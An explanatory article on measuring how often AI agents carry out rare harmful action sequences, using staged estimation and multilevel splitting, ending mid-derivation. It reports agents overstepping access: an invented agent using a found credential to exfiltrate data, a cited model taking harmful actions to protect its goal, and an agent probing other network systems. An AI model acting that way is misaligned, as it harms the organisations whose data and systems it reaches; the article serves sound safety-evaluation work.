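# Estimating the probability that an AI agent carries out a harmful sequence of actions, stage by stage

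## Why rare action sequences are estimated in stages

An AI agent is a language model that acts in repeated steps through tools, together with the software that runs it. An agent may very occasionally carry out a sequence of actions that does real damage, and an evaluator measuring how often this happens can watch thousands of runs without seeing it once. In staged estimation, the evaluator divides the path to the harm into stages, restarts the agent from partly finished runs to measure how often it passes from each stage to the next, and multiplies the measured fractions to estimate the probability of the whole sequence.

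The agent works in a loop. Its software sends the model a prompt with the task, the rules and a description of the tools. The model writes its reasoning and then an action, such as a shell command. The software executes the action in an environment (usually an isolated container or a virtual machine), adds the output to the text, and sends the whole text back for the next step. The loop continues until the agent stops or reaches its step limit. A *trajectory* is one complete run, consisting of the prompt and all the reasoning, actions and tool outputs in order. A *prefix* is the part of a trajectory up to some step.

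A model draws each token (a word or a piece of one) at random from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can lead to different trajectories, and whether a run ends badly is partly chance. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) treats the harmful outcome as a yes-or-no property of the whole trajectory. This suits agents well because a series of tool calls can cause harm even though no single call may look alarming. One of the paper's examples is a combination of tool calls that deletes important data.

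Suppose an agent is asked to repair a failing test on a company server. In 2% of runs, it finds a credential it wasn't given, such as a password in a configuration file. In 5% of those runs, it uses the credential to log in somewhere. In 1% of the runs where it does both, it sends data out of the company without permission. With these invented figures, the probability that a run includes all three steps is 0.02 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.00001, or one in 100,000.

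If such a leak happens in one run out of 100,000, a company that starts the agent 100,000 times a day should expect one a day on average, and has a 63% chance of at least one on any given day. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, make the same calculation for a one-in-a-million harm at a million queries a day. They also put 313 harmful requests to five safety-trained models, with no attempt to trick them. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each once with its most likely response, but to 74.0% at least once in 10,000 random samples. For Olmo-3-7B the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%. These were single replies from fairly small models, and an automatic judge labelled them, so some of the increase may come from the judge's rare mistakes adding up over 10,000 samples. Still, one harmless answer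 to a request is weak evidence that the model would answer it harmlessly in all of 10,000 tries.

### What direct sampling costs

The obvious method is *direct sampling*: run the whole task N times and divide the number of harmful outcomes by N. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that it's right on average. The trouble is its spread. If the true probability is p, the variance of the estimate is p(1−p)/N, and its *relative error*, the standard deviation divided by the true value, is

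√((1−p) / (Np)).

For a relative error of 10%, N has to be about 100/p, which is enough runs to see about 100 harmful outcomes. That means 100 million runs at p = 1 in a million, and 10 million for the credential leak, at 1 in 100,000. In *Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms in an idealized case*, Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset (2014), who have molecular simulation and industrial reliability in mind, call this much computation prohibitive for small probabilities.

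Agent runs are slow, which makes it harder to collect enough of them to observe rare action sequences. In *Belayer*, a paper on a system that lets agent training recover from crashes, Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured a median of 460.8 seconds per trajectory in their workload. If each run took that long, 10 million runs would take about 146 years of sandbox time, and 100 million would take about 1,460. Running them in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the cost.

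With too few runs, no possible estimate is close to the true probability p. If the evaluator runs the credential task 10,000 times, there is about a 90% chance of seeing no leak, which gives an estimate of zero. A single leak gives an estimate of 1 in 10,000, which is ten times too high. An estimate of zero is off by only 0.00001 in absolute terms, but *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021) treats this as a substantial error, because an estimate of a tiny probability is meaningful only if its error is small relative to that probability.

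A record without harmful outcomes still supports an upper bound on their rate. If the true rate is p, the chance of N harmless runs in a row is (1−p)^N. Setting this to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/N, so after N harmless runs the evaluator can put a 95% upper bound of about 3/N on the rate. Ten thousand harmless runs give a bound of 3 in 10,000, thirty times the actual rate in the example. Lowering the bound to 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 runs without a leak, and an agent whose true rate is exactly 1 in 100,000 would produce such a record only one time in twenty.

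### The chain rule for nested stages

Call the stages of the example E1 (the agent has found the credential), E2 (it has found the credential and used it) and E3 (it has found it, used it and sent data out). Every run that belongs to E3 also belongs to E2 and E1. Events with this property are *nested*, and for them the chain rule of probability is exact:

P(E3) = P(E1) × P(E2 | E1) × P(E3 | E2).

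The upright bar means "given". With k stages, the rule is P(Ek) = P(E1) × P(E2 | E1) × … × P(Ek | Ek−1). A run that reaches one stage has passed all the earlier ones, so each factor is conditional on all of them, and the rule doesn't require the steps to be independent. Multiplying the rates at which the separate steps occur across all runs generally gives the wrong answer. The first factor is a *reach probability*, the chance that the agent, left to itself, arrives at a given point. The later factors are *continuation probabilities*, the chances of continuing from one stage to the next.

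A continuation probability is an average over the ways the agent can reach a stage, weighted by how often it takes each. Suppose that in 90% of the runs that reach the credential, the agent comes across it while reading logs and then uses it 1% of the time. In the other 10%, the agent was searching for credentials and uses what it finds 41% of the time. The average is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.41 = 0.05, as in the example. An evaluator who restarts from only one kind of run will measure 0.01 or 0.41 instead, because neither kind of prefix represents the whole stage, even though both satisfy "has found the credential".

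A language model generates text one token at a time, so the probability of a completion is the product of its next-token probabilities, each conditional on all the text before it (*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, 2026). Dividing the sequence into stages groups thousands of these factors into a few that are large enough to measure by counting.

In principle, an evaluator could instead compute the exact probability that the harm eventually follows from any given prefix. Yang and colleagues write this probability as a recursion, in which the value at a prefix is the sum, over every possible next token, of the token's probability times the value at the longer prefix. In the example, the value would start at 1 in 100,000, average 1 in 2,000 over the runs that have found the credential, and average 1 in 100 over those that have used it. But computing it exactly requires summing over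 all continuations. GPT-2 Small, a tiny model by present standards, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are already about 10^47 possible sequences of ten tokens. The value before the first token is also p, the number the evaluator set out to find. She therefore has to sample continuations, which requires prefixes from which the agent can actually continue.

### What a complete prefix contains

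For a model that only writes text, *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal* (Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues, 2025) defines the state as the problem plus all the tokens so far. The model computes its distribution over the next token from that state alone, so two runs with the same problem and tokens have the same distribution.

An agent's text includes its reasoning, so leaving the reasoning out changes the prefix. Anthropic's developer guide *Thinking in tool and multi-turn workflows* requires developers to send the model's reasoning blocks back complete and unmodified with each tool result. According to an Anthropic support page, users receive these blocks in encrypted form, and if they drop some, the request can still go through but the model won't see the missing blocks. An evaluator who restarts the credential agent from its visible actions alone may therefore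 remove the sentences in which it considered whether to log in.

An agent's commands also change its environment by editing files, installing packages and starting processes, and these changes determine what later commands return. Zhou and colleagues therefore define a consistent trajectory prefix as the logged context, the file system and the runtime state (running processes and what they hold in memory), all captured at the same boundary between actions. The usual ways of saving a run each capture only part of this. A trajectory log keeps only the context. A Git copy keeps only part of the file system, since it leaves out untracked files and installed packages. A process checkpoint keeps the running programs but not the files they work on.

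A mismatch between the parts can change what the agent does next. *DeltaBox* (2026), a system for saving and rolling back agent sandboxes, describes setups that undo file edits with Git while a background process keeps running with its old memory, and others that restore a process but leave it with files that have changed since it was saved. In the running example, the transcript might show that the agent has just read a password, while the fresh container it is pasted into has no password file. When the agent next looks at the file, it gets an error, and the evaluator is then measuring how it reacts to the file's disappearance.

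Belayer's definition covers only the state inside the sandbox, because Zhou and colleagues assume that the agent can't write to anything outside. The credential agent can write to other machines, so once it has logged in to one, that machine's state is part of the prefix too. *Planarian* (2026), a tool for taking snapshots of agent state, includes the affected remote services for this reason, even those that offer no way to save their own state.

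The agent's next action depends only on all this and on the model weights, sampling settings and agent software, which are held fixed. The context determines the probabilities of the next action, and the environment determines what the action returns. If the software keeps anything else that affects the run, such as a step counter or a notes file, the prefix should include it too. The history before the restart matters only through what it left in the text and on the machines, so an evaluator can stop a run, save it, and continue it many times.

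### Where the saving comes from

Writing p as a product doesn't by itself make it easier to measure. Suppose the evaluator carries out 10 million full runs of the credential task, and 200,000 of them find the credential, 10,000 use it and 100 send data out. The three fractions are 200,000/10,000,000, 10,000/200,000 and 100/10,000. When she multiplies them, the middle counts cancel and leave 100/10,000,000, which is the raw rate and has the same error. After 1,000 runs, she would expect 20 to find the credential, one to use it and none to send data out, so the product would be zero, as would the direct estimate.

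Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, give a real example of this kind of factorization. They gave Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model, a goal that it could preserve only through a harmful action, and let it act in a simulated mailbox. In the version that spelled out the conflict, 0.768 of 1,880 runs reached a resolution, either the harmful action or a refusal. Of those, 0.590 ended in the harmful action. The product, 0.453, is the fraction of all 1,880 runs that ended in the harmful action. Jaipersaud and Creager note that the factorization "costs no additional samples", but because it uses the same samples, it also makes the estimate of the overall rate no more precise.

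What they got from it was a diagnosis. When the agent had to dig the facts out of the mailbox itself, the harmful rate fell to 0.028, and the two factors show that this was mostly because 84% of the runs never reached a resolution, which is quite different from an agent that refuses. (The labels came from a model acting as judge; in a blind check of 30 runs across the mailbox versions, one of the authors agreed with it on 25.)

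Estimating in stages saves computation because new continuations start at each stage. According to Bréhier and colleagues, a product estimate needs suitable intermediate levels and a way to draw fresh samples from the conditional distribution at each level, so that an independent simulation can estimate each factor. *Split Sampling* (2012) attributes the gain to breaking one small probability into larger ones, which are easier to estimate.

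In the credential example, the evaluator might start 14,700 runs from the prompt and save the roughly 294 that find the credential, each at the moment of discovery. She then starts 5,700 continuations from those prefixes, and about 285 use the credential. She starts another 29,700 from those 285, and about 297 send data out. Each factor is estimated from nearly 300 successes, so its relative error is just under 6%. Errors of independent factors combine roughly as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the product has a relative error of about 10%. This takes 50,100 starts in total, compared with 10 million for direct sampling. Even if every continuation took as long as a full run, the staged method would need about nine months of sandbox time instead of 146 years.

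The factor of 200 is a best case because it treats every continuation as independent, but here about 19 continuations share each prefix at the second stage and about 104 at the third. If some prefixes lead to harm much more often than others, as the searching runs did above, the real error is larger. A saved run can be reused many times. For example, *Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out* (2026), on training agents that operate graphical interfaces, starts several independent continuations from one checkpoint.

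Evaluators of dangerous capabilities already restart agents partway through a task, but from states they prepared themselves. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, describe the usual procedure, in which evaluators divide the task into ordered milestones, set up a starting state for each, and run the agent a few times from there. According to their analysis, the results carry over to deployment only if the agent succeeds at least as often from the prepared states as from the states it reaches by itself, whatever its history, and tests from prepared states don't check this.

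## Choosing the stages

The evaluator needs stages that no harmful run can avoid, because the product of the stage probabilities only counts runs that pass through every stage. The route a competent person would take through the task, which milestones for capability tests often follow, is a poor guide to these stages because an agent can do damage in ways nobody planned for.

### Working backwards from the harm

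The analyst starts with the final outcome and words it so that anyone with the complete record of a run can tell whether it happened. "A customer record has reached a machine outside the company without permission" is specific enough, but "the agent leaks data" is too vague. Then she asks what must have happened before that, and repeats the question for each answer. The agent can't send a record out unless it has had some access to customer records, so "has had access to customer records" is a valid stage.

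*Verification of interlocking systems using statistical model checking* (2016), which concerns railway signalling, writes a nested chain like this as a series of implications:

φ = φM ⇒ φM−1 ⇒ … ⇒ φ1.

Here φ is the rare property. The evaluator can test each arrow by trying to describe a run that has the property on the left but not the one on the right. If she can, the stage on the right isn't necessary.

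A stage should be an event rather than a scripted step. "Has held a working credential, by any means" covers a password in a log, a key in a backup and a token that another program left in memory. "Has searched the configuration files for passwords" covers only one way of getting a credential. In *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (2026), Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues gave agents ten hacking challenges on virtual machines and defined checkpoints by outcome, such as recovering credentials or obtaining a shell, whatever tool the agent used. The judge model's instructions in *DoVer* (2025), a debugging method for multi-agent systems, add the useful rule that a milestone counts as achieved only when the log shows its result, not just an attempt.

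A step also isn't necessary just because most runs take it. If 90% of harmful runs use a particular tool, a stage that requires it excludes the other 10%. In *Capable but Unreliable*, Lee (2026) analysed about 7,000 agent runs and listed the tools that appear in more than half of the successful runs for each task. On 58% of the tasks, the successful runs used very similar sets of tools, but Lee doesn't claim that any of these tools is necessary.

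The evaluator must also be able to recognise each stage from the prefix alone. *Unbiasedness of some generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms* (2015) proves that staged estimates are right on average when a run's whole path so far is enough to determine whether it has reached a level. "Has read the password it will later misuse" fails this condition because it depends on a later action. A judge that marks the stages should see only the prefix. If it reads the finished transcript and marks the step where things started to go wrong, it will tend to mark steps in runs that ended badly, and continuations from those steps will lead to harm too often.

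The stage definitions say "has had" and "has held" because a statement that something has happened stays true for the rest of the run. If a stage were defined as "holds a credential", a run would drop out of it when the credential expired. The evaluator saves the prefix at the moment the run first meets the stage's definition.

### When a harmful run can skip a stage

Suppose the harm is any unauthorised transfer of customer records, and the credential route from the running example leads to it in 1 in 100,000 runs. The test data also contains a forgotten backup of the customer table. The agent opens the backup in 0.6% of runs, and in 0.5% of those it pastes some of the records into a public bug report, so this second route has a probability of 0.00003. If no run leaks records by both routes, the true probability of a leak is 0.00004. The product for the credential stages omits the backup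 route, so it is still 0.00001, a quarter of the true probability. More runs would make this estimate more precise but would not correct it. Evaluators have measured underestimates of this kind on agent tasks with fixed milestones.

Al-Kaswan and colleagues took their checkpoints from published solutions, and they warn that each solution may describe only one of several routes. They saw no other route in the runs they checked by hand. But in one run, after the target machine shut down, the agent scanned the local network and began probing other systems, which is behavior that checkpoints for capturing a flag don't cover.

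One way to fix this is to widen the stage, replacing "has found the credential" and "has used it" with "has had access to customer records, by any means". If every login in the example gives such access, the reach probability is 0.001 + 0.006 = 0.007. The continuation probability is 0.00004/0.007, or about 0.0057, so the product is again the correct 0.00004. However, the wider stage mixes two kinds of prefix. One in seven comes from a login and leads to a leak 1% of the time, while the other six come from the backup and lead to a leak 0.5% of the time, so the evaluator has to keep that proportion when restarting from them.

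She can also estimate each route separately and add the results:

P(leak) = P(leak, access first by login) + P(leak, access first by backup) + P(leak, access first by other means).

Al-Kaswan and colleagues likewise recommend a separate checkpoint sequence for each route. The routes must be disjoint if their probabilities are to be added, or a run that both logs in and opens the backup is counted twice. The word "first" prevents this because each run is counted only under the way it first gained access. The last term covers whatever the evaluator didn't think of, and she may only be able to put an upper bound on it.

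Fixing the order of the stages can also leave out some harmful runs. Suppose a leak requires both access to the records and a working connection to the outside, and the agent can get them in either order. The sequence "access, then connection" leaves out runs in which the agent gets the connection first. The sequence "at least one of the two, then both" includes either order, and its stages are still nested. *AndroidLens* (2025), a benchmark for agents that operate phones, judges ordered and unordered milestones differently. For ordered milestones, the judge searches only the part of the run after the previous milestone. It checks unordered milestones together, since otherwise it would miss any that the agent completed early.

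The evaluator can also safeguard any list of stages by adding "or the leak has already happened" to each one. This follows from the minimum requirement that Jegourel, Legay and colleagues (2015) set for a measure of progress in *Distributed Verification of Rare Properties using Importance Splitting Observers*: a run gets the top score exactly when it satisfies the rare property. With this addition, a leak through the backup passes all the credential stages at once, and the estimate is unbiased provided that the evaluator lets every run continue to its end.

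It's a weak safeguard, though. Among the 14,700 first-stage runs of the example, she would expect 0.44 leaks through the backup. She has a 64% chance of seeing none, which leaves the estimate near 0.00001, while a single leak raises it to about 0.00008. The estimate is right on average over many repetitions, but it is usually far too low. She would do better to read some of the first-stage runs, because about 88 of them open the backup.

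### How many stages to use

With n independent runs at each stage, the squared relative error of the product is roughly the sum of (1−pi)/(n·pi) over the stages, where pi is the probability of passing stage i. For a fixed number of stages k, the variance is smallest when all these probabilities are equal, at p^(1/k), as *Large deviations principle for the Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Algorithm* (2015) notes. For p = 1 in 100,000 and a relative error of 10%, the formula gives:

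| Equal stages | Probability of each | Total starts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00001 | 10,000,000 |
| 2 | 0.003 | 126,000 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 40,900 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 22,500 |
| 7 | 0.19 | 20,500 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 21,600 |
| 20 | 0.56 | 31,100 |

These figures assume that continuations are independent and that every start takes the same amount of compute. If later continuations are shorter and take less compute, somewhat more stages are worthwhile. Either way, most of the saving comes from the first few stages. Using fewer stages is also easier, because each one requires an event that is necessary for the harm and that a judge can recognise.

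The stages needn't be exactly equal in probability. The credential stages, at 2%, 5% and 1%, need 50,100 starts, compared with 40,900 for three equal stages. But the estimate needs far more starts if one stage's probability is still tiny. Two stages with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.00002 need at least 5 million, however the evaluator divides the starts between them.

The evaluator won't know the probabilities in advance, so she needs a pilot run to estimate them. *A Universal Splitting Estimator for the Performance Evaluation of Wireless Communications Systems* (2019) describes a rough first run with evenly spaced levels, which are then adjusted so that each conditional probability is about 0.1. An evaluator whose stages are events described in words can't adjust them numerically, but she can merge two easy stages or look for another event within a hard one. The new event must also be necessary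 for the harm. "Has opened a connection to an outside machine" may seem necessary, but an agent could email the records through the company's own mail server.

### Stages set by a graded score

A graded score can define the stages. Suppose a judge model rates every prefix of a run from 0 to 100 for how close it is to a leak, and a run reaches a stage when its highest score so far is at least some threshold, such as 40. These stages are nested, because a run that has reached 60 has also reached 40. If completed leaks, and only those, score 100, every harmful run reaches every stage.

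Adaptive multilevel splitting sets the thresholds from the runs themselves. *On the Asymptotic Normality of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (Cérou, Delyon and colleagues, 2018) analyses a version that completes N runs and records the highest score each one reached. The algorithm discards the run with the lowest score, copies another run up to the point where it passed that score, and continues the copy from there with new randomness. It repeats this until all N runs have reached the event. After J replacements, the estimated probability of the event is (1−1/N)^J. With N = 100, a probability of 1 in 100,000 takes about 1,146 replacements.

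According to *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2014), choosing thresholds adaptively performs as well, in the limit of many trajectories, as using fixed thresholds in the best possible places. But it requires stored traces, which for an agent means keeping a restorable copy of the machine at every point where the score rose. To use fewer resources, Jegourel and colleagues suggest finding good thresholds with a rough adaptive run, then keeping them fixed for the main estimate.

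The ideal score is the continuation probability, known in this literature as the committor. Jegourel and colleagues define an ideal score less strictly, as one that ranks prefixes by how likely the event is to follow. Ranking prefixes is easier than knowing their probabilities, but still hard. *Coupling rare event algorithms with data-based learned committor functions* (2021) proposes a loop in which the algorithm's runs train an approximate score and the better score produces more useful runs. Yang and colleagues are doubtful about learned scores for language models, because ordinary runs provide only about one example of the event per 1/p runs.

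A score is a poor guide when prefixes with the same score have very different chances of ending in harm. Cérou and colleagues' formula for the variance, divided by N, makes this exact:

σ² = −p² ln p + 2 ∫ u·V(u) du, with u running from p to 1.

Here u is the fraction of runs that reach a given threshold, and V(u) is the variance of the continuation probability among prefixes that have just reached it. With a perfect score, V(u) is zero and only the first term remains. With the worst possible score, the total is at most twice the variance of direct sampling with N runs. The theorem applies to continuous random processes and large N. An agent's score can jump from 10 to 100 in one action, so the theorem is only a guide for agents.

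A judge's rating could easily go wrong in this way. An agent that debates at length whether to take the records, and then declines, may score 70, while an agent that attaches the backup to a bug report without comment may score 10 until its last action. The algorithm would then copy the first run and discard the second before it reaches the harmful action.

*Constructing efficient score functions for rare event simulation in high-dimensional ocean-climate models* (2026) explains that the estimate stays unbiased for almost any score, but its variance depends strongly on which score is chosen. In practice, high variance can look like bias. In one of the simple physical models in *Statistical behavior of adaptive multilevel splitting algorithms in simple models* (2014), a poor score gave estimates that seemed to settle on a wrong value as the number of copies grew. This can happen when many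 estimates are low and an occasional one is very high, as in the backup leaks above. If the evaluator knows that the score neglects a route, she can make extra copies of the runs on that route and give each copy less weight. *Unbiasedness of some generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms* allows this variant.

### Mistakes by the automated judge

A judge model sometimes flags a prefix that hasn't reached the stage. At an intermediate stage, these false positives waste runs but don't bias the product, provided the evaluator restarts from the agent's own prefixes. Suppose the judge flags the 2% of runs that have found the credential and another 2% that haven't and never will. The reach probability doubles to 4%. Half of the saved prefixes are useless, so the continuation probability falls from 5% to 2.5%, and the product is still 0.001. The errors cancel because "the judge has flagged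 this run" is itself a valid stage, which every run with the credential passes.

False negatives bias the estimate. If the judge misses a fifth of the runs that found the credential, and those runs are as dangerous as the rest, the estimate is a fifth too low. The bias is larger if the missed runs are more dangerous, which they may well be. In the running example, agents that were searching for credentials account for only 10% of the runs that find one but 82% of the runs that use it, so a judge that misses all of these runs lowers the estimate by 82%. A miss doesn't bias the estimate if the judge checks the run again after later actions and flags it then. It therefore makes sense to set the judge to flag doubtful cases at intermediate stages.

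No later factor can correct a false positive at the final stage. If 1% of continuations end in a leak and the judge also flags 0.5% of the harmless ones, the measured rate is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.005, or about 0.015, which makes the whole estimate about 50% too high. Direct sampling with the same judge would be far less accurate, giving about 0.005 for a true rate of 0.00001. Of the 29,700 final continuations in the example, the judge would flag about 444, of which 147 would be false positives. Al-Kaswan and colleagues' human raters needed just under an hour per run once they had practice, so checking all 444 would take several hundred hours. Checking a random sample of them takes less time. Better still, the evaluator can plant marked fake records and watch for them at the edge of the network, so that the final decision doesn't depend on the judge model.

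Published agreement figures give some idea of how good such judges are. Al-Kaswan and colleagues had people label 60 runs and measured agreement by Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Pairs of people averaged 0.78. The best automatic combination, in which Gemini 3 Flash summarised the run and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the summary, reached 0.72. With summaries by Grok 4.1 Fast, the same judge fell to −0.26 and the other three judges also scored below zero, apparently because the summaries left out the evidence. Kappa combines misses and false alarms in one number, but an evaluator needs both rates separately for each stage.

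False positives at an intermediate stage no longer cancel out when the evaluator writes the prefix herself. Suppose she multiplies the judge's 4% probability of reaching the stage by the 5% probability of continuing from a forced prefix that actually contains the credential. The product is 0.2%, twice the true value.

### What the milestone leaves out

It would save a lot of work if all the ways of reaching a stage were equivalent. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents*, make this assumption in order to train agents on household, shopping and science tasks, and call it the milestone Markov property:

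P(later segments | milestone state, earlier segments) ≈ P(later segments | milestone state).

A segment is the part of a run between two milestones. They argue that once the agent has picked up an object, its success depends on what it does next, not on how it found the object. They expect this to hold only roughly when resources carry over from one segment to the next, or when time spent early on affects the agent's later chances.

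The property holds exactly when "state" means the complete prefix, but it is an assumption when "state" means only what the milestone records. One of Wang and colleagues' experiments suggests caution about that assumption. When they trained an agent by comparing runs only within segments, without regard to how the whole run ended, success fell from 91.4% to 23.4% on the household tasks, though only from 75.6% to 67.9% on the shopping tasks. They explain that such training can reinforce actions that reach a milestone but lead to failure afterwards. If so, two runs that reach the same milestone can have very different chances of succeeding.

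Lee's data support the same conclusion. After a tool call outside the common set for the task, the next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be outside it too. One odd call may lead to another, or some runs may already have been going wrong. Either way, the run's history helps an evaluator predict what follows.

The stage description "has found the credential" omits details of the credential agent's history that may affect what it does next. The agent may have two steps left before its limit, or fifty, and it may have written in its reasoning that using the password would be wrong. An evaluator who restarts from a single prefix per stage assumes that none of these details matter. She can avoid this assumption by restarting from many of the agent's own prefixes, in the proportions in which the agent produces them. She can check how much the details matter by comparing continuation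 rates across the saved prefixes. If the rates fall into clear groups, as with the 1% and 41% in the running example, she can treat the groups as separate routes.

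## Restarting from the agent's own partial runs

An evaluator who wants to restart from many of the agent's own prefixes, in the right proportions, can use the *splitting* algorithm. With a fixed number of starts at each stage, she proceeds as follows:

1. Start the agent n1 times from the prompt. Stop each run when it reaches stage 1 or ends by itself.
2. Save every prefix that reached stage 1, together with its environment, and record the fraction of runs that got there.
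3. Draw n2 starting points at random from the saved set, putting each one back after drawing it. Continue each until it reaches stage 2 or ends.
4. Save the prefixes that reached stage 2, record the fraction, and go on in the same way to the last stage.
5. Multiply the fractions.

With 2,000 starts per stage in the credential example, about 40 of the first runs find the credential. The evaluator draws from these 40 prefixes 2,000 times, so each comes up about 50 times, and about 100 of the continuations use the credential. She then draws from those 100 prefixes 2,000 times, and about 20 of the continuations send data out. The estimate is 40/2,000 × 100/2,000 × 20/2,000 = 0.00001, from 6,000 starts in total.

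A single action sometimes takes the agent past two stages, such as a shell command that reads the password and logs in with it. The prefix ending in that action belongs in the saved set for stage 1, and every draw of it in the next round counts as an immediate success. Each continuation also needs fresh randomness, because with a fixed random seed the evaluator may get the same run 50 times from one prefix.

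### From particle physics to language-model agents

Kahn and Harris described splitting in a paper on particle transmission in *Monte Carlo Method* (1951), the proceedings of a 1949 symposium. Glasserman, Heidelberger and colleagues quote their rule in *Multilevel Splitting for Estimating Rare Event Probabilities* (1999). When a simulated particle enters a more important region, it splits into two particles, each with half the weight, which then move independently. Halving the weights keeps the total weight unchanged on average, however many particles the simulation creates.

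*Multistability and rare spontaneous transitions in barotropic β-plane turbulence* (2020) traces the idea to unpublished work by John von Neumann during the Manhattan Project, and describes it as more or less forgotten until the 1990s. But Cérou and Guyader write in *Adaptive Particle Techniques and Rare Event Estimation* (2007) that Bayes proposed it for queues in 1970, and that M. and J. Villén-Altamirano rediscovered it twenty years later for telecommunications.

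These older versions make a fixed number of copies of each run that reaches a stage. In the credential example, 50 copies at stage 1 and 20 at stage 2 would again give about 2,000 continuations each time. The estimate is the number of leaks divided by 2,000 × 50 × 20. Glasserman and colleagues showed that, in their models, if a run passes a stage with probability p, the best number of copies is about 1/p, so that on average one copy gets through. With more copies, the number of runs grows very rapidly, and with fewer, the advantage over direct sampling disappears. An evaluator doesn't know p exactly, so with fixed copying she can't predict how many runs she will need. The version with random draws, which Cérou and Guyader attribute to Del Moral, keeps the number of starts constant.

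Au and Beck's *Estimation of Small Failure Probabilities in High Dimensions by Subset Simulation* (2001) adapted the idea to structural engineering. One of its examples is a five-storey building in an uncertain earthquake. Subset simulation draws new samples within each intermediate event using a Markov chain, which makes small changes to existing samples and rejects changes that leave the event. An evaluator doesn't need the Markov chain, because an agent's run unfolds step by step and she can get a sample from the right distribution by continuing from a saved prefix.

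Cérou and Guyader then introduced adaptive multilevel splitting, which sets its thresholds from the runs. On a random process with a known crossing probability of about 2.4 in 10 billion, 20,000 runs gave an error as low as 5%. Direct sampling would need about 1.7 trillion runs for the same relative error.

In 2026, researchers applied both kinds of method to language models. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, estimate how often a random input makes a particular token the model's top choice, at probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. They split on the model's internal activations rather than on text, in models with one, two and four layers. Their Markov chain draws from a fitted approximation of the activations, so the estimate is unbiased only if that approximation is right. The event is also a single token, so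 their results provide little evidence about long runs with tools.

*Agentic Monte Carlo* (Hwang, Suri and colleagues, 2026) runs several copies of an agent in parallel on shopping, science and crafting tasks, and at certain steps drops some partial runs and duplicates others. A learned value function predicts how much more reward the agent will earn from each partial run. A run whose prospects improve gains weight, which makes it more likely to be kept. Splitting is the special case of this resampling in which a run has weight 1 if it has reached the stage and 0 otherwise. In general, the product of the average weights between resamplings estimates the probability or expected value that the weights encode.

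Hwang and colleagues don't need that product, because they want good runs and often keep only the best one. Their value function also learns from ordinary runs, so for a rare harm it would have the problem that Yang and colleagues see in learned scores. Hwang and colleagues also cite a 2023 finding by Lioutas and colleagues that standard sampling of this kind runs short of distinct samples when rewards are sparse, and a harm that occurs once in 100,000 runs would be a very sparse reward.

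### Why the product is right on average

Let q(x) be the chance that the agent goes on from a stage-1 prefix x to stage 2, and suppose M of the n1 first runs reach stage 1. Given the saved set, the expected fraction of continuations that reach stage 2 is the average of q(x) over the M saved prefixes. Multiplying it by the first fraction, M/n1, cancels M:

(M/n1) × (1/M) Σ q(xi) = (1/n1) Σ q(xi),

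where the sum runs over the runs that reached stage 1. Each of the n1 runs contributes on average P(E1) × P(E2 | E1), which is the probability the evaluator wants. For more stages, she repeats the argument with q(x) as the chance of passing all the remaining ones. If a stage has no successes, the estimate for that repetition is zero, and the average includes it.

This works for any number of runs, even if the prefixes differ greatly, but the guarantee covers only the product of the fractions. If the first saved set happens to contain few dangerous prefixes, the second fraction will be low, and the prefixes that pass may be unrepresentative at the third stage too. An evaluator who repeats the procedure should therefore average the products, not the fractions. Suppose one repetition gives fractions of 0.02, 0.01 and 0.002, and another gives 0.02, 0.09 and 0.02. The average of the products is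 0.0000182, but the product of the average fractions is 0.000011.

The guarantee fails if she restarts only from the prefixes that look most dangerous. If she kept only the searching prefixes of the running example, after which the agent uses the credential 41% of the time, she would get 0.02 × 0.41 × 0.01 = 0.000082, about eight times the true value. She can still run extra continuations from the searching prefixes if she corrects for it. For example, she can run half of the continuations from searching prefixes and half from the others, measure the two rates separately, and weight them by the groups' shares of the saved set, 10% and 90%.

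Choosing stages after looking at the data can also bias the estimate. Suppose one run in 2,000 does something alarming, and the evaluator makes that behavior a stage with a reach probability of 1/2,000. She wouldn't have defined the stage without that run, so the fraction is likely to be too high. Defining the stages on pilot runs and measuring them on new ones avoids this problem. Cérou and Guyader quote a rule of thumb from Garvels's 2000 thesis, which is to spend 10% of the simulation effort on a trial run that sets the thresholds. Garvels warns that too small a trial can send the main simulation to the wrong area.

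Adaptive splitting can give an unbiased estimate even though it sets its thresholds from the same runs it counts. Bréhier and colleagues proved this for an idealised version, however many runs the algorithm replaces at a time. In practice, whether the estimate is unbiased depends on how the algorithm handles ties, and a judge model that rates prefixes from 0 to 100 will produce many ties. If 30 of 100 runs tie for the lowest score, the algorithm must discard all 30, multiply the estimate by 0.7, and copy only runs with higher scores. *Unbiasedness of some generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms* reports tests of a version that always replaced one run, even when several tied for the lowest score. Its average estimate was about half the right value when the true probability was 3.6 in 10,000, and almost 100 times too low when the true probability was 1.2 in 10 billion.

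### The error with independent continuations

An unbiased estimate can still be far off in any one repetition. The simplest case to work out is the one in which every prefix at a stage has the same continuation probability. The fraction of successes among ni independent tries has mean pi and variance pi(1−pi)/ni, so the mean of its square is

pi² × (1 + (1−pi)/(ni·pi)).

For independent fractions, the mean square of the product is the product of the mean squares. Dividing by the square of the true probability and subtracting 1 gives the squared relative error:

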